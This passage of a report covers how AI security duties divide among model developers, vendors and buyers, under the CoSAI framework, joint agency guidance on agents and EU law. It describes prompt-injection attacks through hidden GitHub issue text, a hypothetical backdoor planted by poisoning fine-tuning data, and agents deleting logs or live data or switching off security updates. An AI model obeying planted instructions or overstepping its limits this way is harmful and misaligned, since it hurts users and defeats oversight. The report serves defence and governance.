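The dissent does not settle how to divide the work between an application vendor and a buyer, because the study's term "deployer" covers both companies that build AI into products for others and companies that use AI internally.

The ratings also need careful interpretation, because each combined whether an actor ought to act, whether it can, and how much it contributes to the harm. A 5 for model developers could mean that they are able to fix security flaws, or only that they should try. Just nine panellists reported working for a frontier AI company, so the panel mostly assigned the work to other people. The study is good evidence of what experts expect from model developers, but much weaker evidence that developers can meet those expectations alone.

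### Vendors that leave security to the user

Some developers expect users to take on risks that the users cannot see. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025. The researchers had access to the code of at least one of the products.

The first product was an assistant that helped developers fix faults reported on GitHub. It started work when a project's owner added a special tag to a report. The testers hid instructions in a report, which the owner could not see on the page but the assistant still read. The testers eventually gained control of the machine running the assistant, from which they could reach copies of other projects' code.

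When the testers asked what protections had been in place, the development team answered that users who tag a report are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". An owner can't meaningfully consent to invisible instructions. Under CoSAI's autonomy levels, the developer would probably be accountable instead, because one tag set off a series of steps, and the developer is accountable at that level.

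The second product let people build and publish their own agents. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they assumed that users would add safeguards before using an agent for real work. But users could not have fixed many of the weaknesses, which were in the hosting environment that ran their code. This environment could connect freely to the internet, held internal certificates and kept data that later users might be able to read. The model was not a substitute for proper isolation either, because it ran some code even after identifying it as potentially unsafe.

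Eykholt and colleagues conclude that AI developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. Two products are too few to show how common this is, but Google reportedly took a similar position in its reply to the Mexican developers. xAI left a report of the Grok flaw unresolved, and Cline did the same with Khan's warnings until he published them.

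Eykholt and colleagues would rather make security easier than demand more expertise. They want researchers to supply ready-made, secure environments for running agents, which a developer could add with a few simple commands.

### Flaws that cross layers

The Cline attack is a hard test for CoSAI's framework because the attack passed through products from Anthropic, GitHub and Cline. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for "integration security". This correctly assigns accountability to Cline, but it does not determine when GitHub should have restricted the shared build cache.

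Dividing responsibility gets harder when a buyer connects two finished products. Suppose the insurer's assistant summarises incoming documents and passes the summaries to an accounting agent from another vendor. An instruction that a stranger put in a document could pass through both products. Each vendor is responsible for its own application and the insurer is responsible for connecting them, but the insurer can't see how either product filters text. It can limit what the accounting agent may do, or ask both vendors to test the combination.

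CoSAI also departs from its own principle of one accountable party. Its list of required evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Its summary table marks every layer as "provider-managed" on the provider's side, even for self-run systems, where the customer is fully accountable. A buyer that copies this table into a contract would leave it unclear who is accountable, which the framework was meant to settle.

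CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to contracts and the law. It cites an airline whose chatbot misstated its bereavement fare policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer $812.02. A company can recover such a payment from the chatbot's supplier only if a contract or law gives it a claim. CoSAI therefore advises organisations to agree on remedies with their suppliers, and a buyer should do so before an incident.

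### Duties without the means to perform them

CoSAI lists "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior" as a responsibility of buyers that run their own models. A buyer that downloads a model can't be fully accountable for how its training data was governed, because it didn't choose the data and usually can't see it. Elsewhere, CoSAI more sensibly makes model providers responsible for checking their data sources. The buyer can still choose a well-documented model and limit what the model can do.

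CoSAI makes the buyer accountable for managing identities and access, although the platform provider does much of the work. This can be reasonable because the buyer can decide who gets access and check the settings. For the parts the buyer can't see, CoSAI suggests requesting evidence, such as descriptions of a model's limits, results of simulated attacks and independent audits of the platform.

This kind of evidence helps a buyer reject careless suppliers, but it can't show that a provider is secure today. The three inference providers in the Dragos test did not know about their intruders, so they could have answered a buyer's questionnaire honestly but incorrectly.

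### Control and information

The Delphi expert's principle that responsibility should follow control is a good start, but a party can't use its control to fix a problem it doesn't know about. A party should therefore be responsible for preventing a failure if it could have done so at reasonable cost and if it knew, or could reasonably have found out, that it needed to. When one party has the information and another has the control, the first must share what it knows and the second must act on it.

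This division of responsibility corrects several of the awkward results above. Microsoft is responsible for SearchLeak, because it designed how links open Copilot. The buyer is responsible for a false policy in its own document store, because it controls who can add documents. A model provider has to disclose how easily attackers can hijack its model, because the buyer needs to know this to decide what to connect to it.

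The rule works less well when several parties could each have prevented the harm. Both Cline and GitHub could have stopped the attack on Cline, and the rule makes both responsible without ranking them. Ranking them by whose fix was easiest would put Cline first. But GitHub's fix also protected other projects, so the easiest fix for one victim may not be the best one overall.

A supplier can also shift responsibility to customers by adding a setting. Vercel's "sensitive" setting nominally gave customers control over their secrets, but it was off by default. Whoever chooses a default should be responsible for what happens to the many customers who never change it.

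The rule fails when nobody could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost. Some attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model in the public contest, so an attack may succeed even when the model provider, the vendor and the buyer have all done their work well. The buyer is not responsible merely because it could have chosen not to connect the assistant to its files. A buyer can always choose not to buy a product, so by that reasoning it would be responsible for every failure of every product it used. The parties have to decide in advance who bears the loss, through the contract, the price or insurance.

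## The six-agency guidance on AI agents: assigning the work inside an organisation

CoSAI makes the buyer accountable for managing an agent's access, but someone inside the company still has to decide what that access should be. The department that wanted the agent may leave this decision to the security team, which may assume that the people who manage the company's logins have already made it.

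On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced guidance on running agents, written with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), addresses developers, vendors and operators (the organisations that run agents). The agencies tell organisations to define who owns the risk, but rarely say which internal team should do what.

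The agencies' main advice is that an organisation should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It should also ask whether it needs an agent at all, since it may be able to simplify a repetitive process or drop it. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency.

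### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and recommend dozens of controls. The table gives one risk and one control for each category.

| Category | A risk | A control |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker who compromises one tool gains all the access of the agent that uses it | Give the agent only the access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the task ends |
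| Design and configuration | The system checks a permission once, at start-up, and relies on it from then on | Check the agent's identity and permission again at every request |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise a server's uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts | Set hard limits that the agent cannot override |
| Structure | One agent produces false information, and other agents accept it as true | Separate agents by function and control what passes between them |
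| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Keep a single audit log of all exchanges between agents |

The categories overlap, so they are more useful as a checklist than for classifying incidents. In the agencies' example of a behaviour risk, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. It could do so only because the organisation had let it write to the whole file system and act on requests from people outside the IT team, so tighter permissions would have prevented the harm.

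An organisation that puts reversibility first decides how much freedom to give an agent by asking how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, includes a case study of how Dayos, which builds agent software, did this. The company scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos still saves $121,000 a year in licence fees for the system the agent replaced.

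However, Dayos scores password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which is true of honest mistakes but not always of attacks. If an attacker tricks the agent into resetting someone's password, Dayos can reset it again, but it can't recover any data the attacker copied before then. Buyers should consider attacks as well as mistakes when they judge whether an action is reversible.

An agent can break its instructions, so they are no substitute for technical limits on what it can do. Crowell & Moring cite a company founder whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, although it had been instructed not to guess or run destructive commands. IMDA recommends access controls that prevent an agent from calling a tool, rather than a prompt asking it not to.

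### A procurement agent from purchase to incident

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts because they appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal activity.

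Under the agencies' standard, this organisation should not have let the agent approve payments at all, because payments are neither low-risk nor easy to reverse. The agent could still compare quotes, match invoices to orders and draft messages.

The agencies' example starts after the purchase, but the organisation could have learned about the tool beforehand. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published separate guidance on AI supply chains, with questions for buyers to put to suppliers. Adapted to this agent, the most useful are:

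- Where did the training data come from, and how does the supplier know that nobody has tampered with it?
- How does the supplier check that the model's files contain no malicious code or changes?
- Which other software and outside services does the product depend on, and who checks them?
- Which companies can see the buyer's data, where do they store it, and do they train on it?
- Will the supplier report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as it discovers them?

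The Directorate also advises buyers to require a bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to write security duties and audit rights into the contract. For agents, IMDA advises buyers to ask whether the product gives each agent its own identity and logs each agent's tool use. If the product does not, the buyer can limit what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

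A vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to answer the first question, and a small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get audit rights. Many companies never ask. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

The worst mistake in the example is how the agent is set up. It would be safer to let the agent read only the contracts it needs and create draft orders, while a person in finance releases each payment. The agencies recommend starting with little access and widening it in phases, as the organisation learns how the agent behaves.

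Once an agent is in operation, the risk can grow without any change to its permissions. Suppose the warehouse team connects another agent that orders stock from any supplier the procurement agent has marked as approved. A false approval can now also trigger a delivery and an invoice. Such a connection therefore needs the same review as a new permission.

When the attacker compromises the tool, the safer setup limits the damage to false drafts and altered invoices. The person releasing a payment can catch a changed bank account by comparing it with a record the agent cannot edit. The security team then stops the agent, and the identity team, which manages accounts and logins, revokes its credentials. Context.ai took the first step but did not complete the second. The developers remove the tool and check what the warehouse agent accepted from the procurement agent. Meanwhile, procurement staff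 warn the affected suppliers and process urgent orders by hand.

### One accountable owner for each task

The table below gives each task one accountable owner, who may need other teams to do part of the work. Assignments marked "Agencies" come from the guidance, and those marked "Inferred" are based on who has the knowledge or control the task requires.

| Task | Accountable owner | Basis |
|---|---|---|
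| Decide what the agent is for and accept the remaining risk | Business owner | Inferred |
| Put the security questions to the supplier | Procurement | Inferred |
| Write audit rights, incident reporting and limits on data use into the contract | Legal | Inferred |
| Decide which data the agent may read or change | Data owner | Inferred |
| Build in a separate identity, logging and a way to interrupt the agent | Developers | Agencies |
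| Keep the inventory of agents, issue credentials and remove unused ones | Identity team | Inferred; the agencies direct their advice on a registry mainly to developers |
| Decide which actions need a person's approval | Business owner | Partly agencies, who leave this to system designers or operators |
| Monitor the agent and investigate alerts | Security team | Partly agencies, who leave this to operators |
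| Stop the agent in an emergency | Security team | Inferred |

Only the developers' row comes entirely from the guidance. If the company buys a finished agent, those developers work for the vendor, so before signing, procurement has to confirm that the features exist. The agencies insist that the agent must never decide for itself when it needs approval.

IMDA says more about internal teams. In its illustration, senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams build and monitor the agent, and cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and test them by simulating attacks. It makes sense for product teams to monitor the agent because they know best how it normally behaves. But the false payments in the procurement example looked normal, and a security team is more likely to connect them with a compromised tool elsewhere. Monitoring by either team can work if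 one team has to respond to every alert.

A small company cannot spread nine tasks over seven departments. If one person handles most of them, someone else should at least release the payments.

### What the main controls cost

A company first needs an inventory of its agents, because it can't restrict or stop an agent it doesn't know about. The agencies want companies to keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it. If unlisted agents aren't denied access, the registry depends on employees remembering to update it. It also goes out of date quickly. Jai Dargan, who runs an identity security company, points out in Stojan's article that an agent that exists for a minute will not appear in a quarterly review.

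Each agent also needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. According to a Cloud Security Alliance note that Stojan cites, 43% of organisations run agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them work under an employee's identity. These figures are rough because the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods. Sharing identities makes incidents harder to handle, because cancelling a shared account stops every agent that uses it, and an agent working under an employee's name leaves the same traces as the employee. Separate identities mean more credentials to manage, and IMDA warns that current systems work poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions or creates further agents. A separate identity also doesn't prove that a request is honest, since the procurement agent was using its own identity when it approved the attacker's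 payments.

Least privilege limits what such an attack can achieve, but someone has to work out in advance what the agent will need, and companies often buy agents for work they can't fully specify. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps failing and employees press for wider ones. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents that come with purchased software to that software. This prevents an agent in one product from acting on data in another, but it also gives up automation across products. Even minimal access leaves some risk, since an agent that needs to draft payments can draft a false one.

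The agencies require a person's approval for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. This control weakens with overuse, a problem often called approval fatigue. If an agent requests 200 approvals a day and each takes a minute to check properly, the reviewer has three hours and twenty minutes of work. If nearly every request is sound, the reviewer will soon approve them without reading. Limiting approvals to payments into new or changed bank accounts might reduce the number to ten, but a false invoice from an existing supplier would then go through unchecked.

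IMDA describes a related problem, automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has been reliable so far. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves hundreds of requests within seconds is probably not reading them. A low rate of refusals is harder to interpret, because most of the agent's requests may deserve approval. A company could test whether reviewers are checking requests by occasionally inserting one they ought to refuse.

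The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions. This saves staff time, but the same planted text may mislead all the agents if they are built on the same model.

If something goes wrong anyway, investigators need logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. If a procurement agent approved a payment, for example, the logs should record the approval, the request, the documents the agent retrieved, what each tool returned and the name of anyone who gave approval. The agencies want these records kept where the agent cannot alter them, and want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Such logs are large and repetitive, and they collect contracts and personal data in one place, which makes them worth stealing. Investigators also can't fully explain from the logs why the agent acted as it did. The same prompt can lead to different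 actions, so rerunning it may not reproduce the error.

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to have a way to interrupt or halt agents. A company has to test its method before it needs to use it, because halting the main program may leave scheduled jobs or other agents running. The test interrupts normal work, and the business needs staff who can do the agent's work by hand, which gets harder for them as they lose practice. Stopping an agent can't reverse a payment that has already left the bank, so it works best with limits on what the agent can do before anyone notices a problem.

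### Security team or business unit

A security team that owned every agent could apply the same rules to all of them and would see connections between agents that individual departments miss. It would also gain nothing from the savings an agent brings. A department that benefits from those savings has a reason to ask for wide access and skip a slow approval step, while the harm from a breach is shared with the rest of the company.

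But a security team doesn't know whether a changed delivery clause is fraud or an ordinary renegotiation, and can't judge whether faster purchasing is worth the risk. If it has to decide for every department, requests will queue, and employees may connect tools without asking, as the Vercel employee did. The business unit will also have little reason to be careful if the risk officially belongs to someone else.

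In a case study for IMDA, PwC Singapore gives the business side ownership of an agent system that drafts internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight, a risk team advises on controls, and a technical team builds and monitors the system. This is sensible for drafting reports, because a person can correct a poor draft before anyone relies on it. An agent that can move money needs a stronger check than a risk team's advice. The business unit should own such an agent and pay for its monitoring and approvals, so that the agent doesn't look cheaper than it is. The security team should set minimum controls that the unit can't waive, and be able to stop the agent without the unit's consent.

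Large companies already tend to place responsibility for AI outside the security team. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) by IANS, which sells security research, and the recruiter Artico Search. The CISO had primary accountability for AI governance at 26% of companies with revenue under $1 billion, but at only 7% of those with $10 billion or more. At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI most often had primary accountability (22%). Only 73 respondents worked at companies that large, so the 7% represents about five people.

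Between 15% and 19% of respondents, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. AI governance covers much more than agents, so a company could lack such an executive and still have a clear owner for each agent. But if its business unit and security team disagree about stopping an agent, nobody has clear authority to decide.

### What companies report about their preparations

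Outsiders can rarely see how a company controls its agents, but they can read what it publishes. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026), by the team behind the Delphi study of 272 experts, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 96% use AI in their operations or products, and 15% acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems as a risk. More than twice as many (35%) acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons. Across the top 1,000, an estimated 2.4% acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 6.4%).

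This evidence covers only what companies disclose, and a company may manage a risk well without publishing anything about it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some measure against AI risks but rarely linked it to a particular risk. They collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the six agencies published their guidance, so the study can't show whether companies have followed it.

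In February 2026, Arkose Labs surveyed 300 company leaders responsible for security, fraud, identity or AI. Stevenson reports the results in *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*. Of these leaders, 97% expected an AI agent to cause a material security or fraud incident within 12 months, while an average of 6% of security budgets went to that risk. The survey also found that 57% of organisations had no formal governance controls for agents, and only 26% of leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

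Arkose Labs (2026) sells products that identify and control agents, so it benefits if companies decide they spend too little on this. The 97% figure measures expectations, and the 12 months do not end until February 2027. The stated margin of error of 5.6 percentage points covers only random sampling error, not bias in the questions or in who chose to answer.

The contrast between 97% and 6% is also less alarming than it looks, because almost everyone can expect an incident without expecting it to cause a large share of their losses. A company that follows the six agencies' advice to handle AI within its existing security work may pay for much of its protection from the general budget for logins and monitoring. The finding about proof is more useful, because it identifies a specific weakness that separate identities and better logs would reduce.

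The UK government has no product to sell, and its survey covers many more small firms. DSIT and the Home Office found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it in late 2025. Of these, 24% had security practices in place to manage AI's risks. The share may be higher among businesses already using AI, because some of those still considering it had nothing to secure yet.

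## European Union law: which security duties fall on the buyer

Unlike CoSAI's framework and the six agencies' guidance, the European Union's laws are binding, and regulators can fine a buyer that neglects its duties under them. The best known is the AI Act of 2024, but its main security rules cover only "high-risk" systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a buyer's most important legal duties come from data-protection and cybersecurity laws that apply to AI as well as other software.

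### How the AI Act divides the work

A system can be high-risk because EU product-safety law covers it, as with some medical devices, or because it is meant for one of eight listed areas, such as education. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents fall under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An office assistant such as Copilot normally isn't high-risk, even if it could leak a lot of data. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would be high-risk, because the list includes tools that filter job applications.

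Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. This is usually the application vendor, even if another company trained the model. The buyer is the deployer.

The provider has the main security duty. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must withstand outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components, inputs designed to make the model err and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in a CV, is not listed but is arguably an input designed to make the model err.

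It remains unclear how much resistance to attack the Act requires. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research on resisting attacks tests models. A system must also perform "consistently" throughout its "lifecycle", and the Act defines neither term. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one such standard, on quality management.

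The deployer's duties in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* mostly concern daily operation. The buyer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. If using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, the buyer must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. If the buyer controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. A backdoor can stay hidden for longer, so a buyer has reason to keep logs beyond six months where data-protection law allows.

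Under Article 26, a buyer's duty to defend the system against attackers comes mainly from the instructions for use, which the buyer must follow. The article does not impose that duty directly. If the instructions require the buyer to restrict who can upload documents and the buyer lets everyone upload them, the buyer has breached the article.

Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this group. These developers must test their models against attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. An inference provider that only runs another company's model does not normally have these duties, so Article 55 would do little about break-ins like those Dragos found. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the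 Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, although the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

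| Rule | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Every provider and deployer | 2 February 2025 |
| Security of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Model providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Articles 15, 25 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
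| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. National authorities received powers over other systems the same day, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that each country can begin enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

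Article 4 therefore imposes the only duty in the table that already applies to ordinary buyers. The Omnibus also weakened this duty, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a vendor sold the first unit of a high-risk system before the start date, the high-risk rules cover that system only once its design changes significantly. A company that buys a recruitment tool in 2026 could therefore use it after December 2027 without it or the vendor having these duties. The exemption may not last long, because vendors often update AI products. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

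### A poisoned recruitment model

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and a company buys a product that ranks job applicants. It fine-tunes the product's model on its own hiring records. An attacker with a stolen login has already altered a few dozen of those records, inserting an unusual phrase into old CVs and raising the performance ratings of the people who wrote them. The model learns to give a high rank to any applicant whose CV contains the phrase. A few dozen is a realistic number, since Souly and colleagues needed about as many to create a simple backdoor.

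Who had to prevent this depends on whether the fine-tuning made the company a provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a buyer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If the vendor offers fine-tuning as a feature and has assessed it, the company probably remains a deployer.

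| Duty | If the company is still a deployer | If the company has become the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system resist poisoning | Vendor | Company |
| Check the records used for fine-tuning | Unclear | Company |
| Oversee and monitor the rankings | Company | Company |
| Keep the logs it controls | Company | Company |
| Supply technical documents and known weaknesses | Vendor, through its instructions for use | Vendor, to help the company comply |

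The "unclear" entry marks a serious gap. A deployer must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative, but the Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces its output, such as a new applicant's CV. The old hiring records are training data, for which the Act makes providers responsible. The vendor may never see those records, and the company that controls them has no express duty to check them for tampering. A vendor can close the gap by requiring such checks in its instructions, which the company must follow.

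It is also uncertain whether poisoning can make a modification substantial. The same fine-tuning on clean records might have left the system compliant. On one reading, the company changed the system and is responsible for the result. On another, the attacker's records caused the failure, so the company never made a substantial modification. The first is more practical because an authority could apply it without establishing what the attacker did. But it would make the victim a provider after the event, when it would be too late to do the assessment required in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between suppliers.

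If the company instead builds its own recruitment tool from a general-purpose assistant, it becomes the provider because it has changed the assistant's purpose, even without fine-tuning. The assistant's developer must normally give the new provider documents, information about known failures and access for testing, and the Omnibus introduced fines for refusing. But the developer does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A company that ignores such a statement takes on all the provider's duties with no right to the developer's help. The vendor of a product already meant for recruitment could not rely on this exemption, since its product is high-risk from the start.

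A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model might also become responsible for the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act leaves this open and that the Commission has tried to fill the gap with non-binding guidelines. As the law firm Freshfields describes the test, a company becomes the model's provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a given model, compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so if the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A hundred thousand hiring records of 1,000 tokens each total 100 million tokens, less than 0.001% of the original, so ordinary fine-tuning will almost never reach it.

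Complying as a provider is difficult even without an attack. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a recruitment system that used another company's model without fine-tuning it. The system's provider is responsible for compliance, but may lack the technical information to prove it because the model's developer keeps that information secret. The Act requires the provider and the developer to have a written agreement on information and access. A company should have this agreement in place before it starts fine-tuning.

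### Duties that apply to any AI system

If the same attack happened in December 2026, Articles 15, 25 and 26 would not yet apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would, because hiring records are personal data. Under the GDPR, the company and any supplier that processes the data on the company's behalf must take security measures appropriate to the risk, including protecting the data from tampering as well as theft. The company may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees that they will take such measures.

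Unlawful alteration of personal data counts as a breach, so the company would normally have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the changed records, unless the change was unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. It is less clear whether there was a breach if the attacker submitted misleading applications without breaking in and the company later used them for training, because nobody altered a record. The company could still have failed to protect its system.

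Financial firms have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank that outsources technology remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, and for critical or important functions it must secure rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A bank that uses a rented model for such a function therefore can't accept standard terms that rule out audits. European supervisors can oversee the most important suppliers directly, but the bank's own duties still apply. An unapproved tool like the one at Vercel would still be missing from the register.

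The NIS2 Directive mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. EU countries had to turn it into national law by October 2024, and several were late. The directive requires organisations to include supply-chain security in their risk management, and management can be liable for failures. An organisation must consider the weaknesses of each *direct* supplier. If a hospital reaches a model through an aggregator, the aggregator is its direct supplier, but the company that runs the model may not be. Dragos found the intruders at the company running the model. The hospital must still manage risks to its own systems, so it should ask the aggregator who else receives its prompts.

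### What shifts towards suppliers

The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to ship them with secure default settings, give outside researchers a way to report flaws, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

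These rules would help with failures such as Cline's unanswered vulnerability reports, but the Act generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only online, unless a product needs the service to work. Many AI tools are such services, so their buyers still depend on contracts and on whatever duties the supplier has under NIS2.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a person who suffers injury or damage to private property can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

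Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company cannot use it to recover its own losses. The directive also would not help most applicants harmed by the poisoned recruitment model, because it does not cover discrimination or lost wages on their own. Those applicants would need another legal basis, such as employment or data-protection law. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market can become liable as the manufacturer.

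### What a contract can move

A contract can decide which company bears a loss. Suppose a vendor charges €50,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. If the vendor's failure costs the buyer €2 million, the buyer recovers €50,000 and bears the remaining €1.95 million. An indemnity, in which the vendor promises to cover particular claims against the buyer, helps only if it is exempt from the cap and the vendor has enough money to pay. A young company such as Context.ai could hardly have compensated all of Vercel's customers.

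Contracts can also create useful duties in advance, such as quick notice of a break-in or a ban on forwarding prompts. The buyer should get a written statement of whether the vendor's assessment covers fine-tuning, because that may decide who the provider is.

A contract cannot remove duties to regulators or injured people. A bank cannot contract out of its responsibility under DORA, and a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to injured people under the product liability rules. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by a breach can claim full compensation from any company responsible for part of it, and that company must then recover the other companies' shares from them. Breaches of the AI Act's provider or deployer duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national law may limit whether a supplier can reimburse these fines.

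The AI Act's one apparent exception is in Article 25, which allows a contract to allocate the duties differently when a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system. The article doesn't include this wording for substantial modifications or changes of purpose, so a buyer that fine-tunes a system can't rely on a clause stating that the vendor remains the provider.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and liability for attacks

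The chatbot ruling that CoSAI cites came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that he could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

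The false policy was an error, not an attack. If an outsider had planted it, the customer would have been just as unable to notice, but the tribunal would have had to decide whether the airline took reasonable care against tampering. The airline would have a weak defence if it had let anyone edit the chatbot's source documents, and a better one if its vendor had missed a new kind of attack. The decision also does not bind other courts, even in Canada.

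Two months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on a case in which hackers stole personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency and more than six million people's details appeared online. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it cannot avoid paying compensation merely because criminals caused the damage. Fear that someone will misuse their data can be enough for people to claim compensation.

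Neither case involved an attack on an AI system, but the Bulgarian ruling interprets the GDPR, which applies whenever an assistant handles personal data. If instructions planted in an email made the assistant leak customer files, the buyer would need records from before the attack to show why it had given the assistant access to those files and what it had done to limit the risk.
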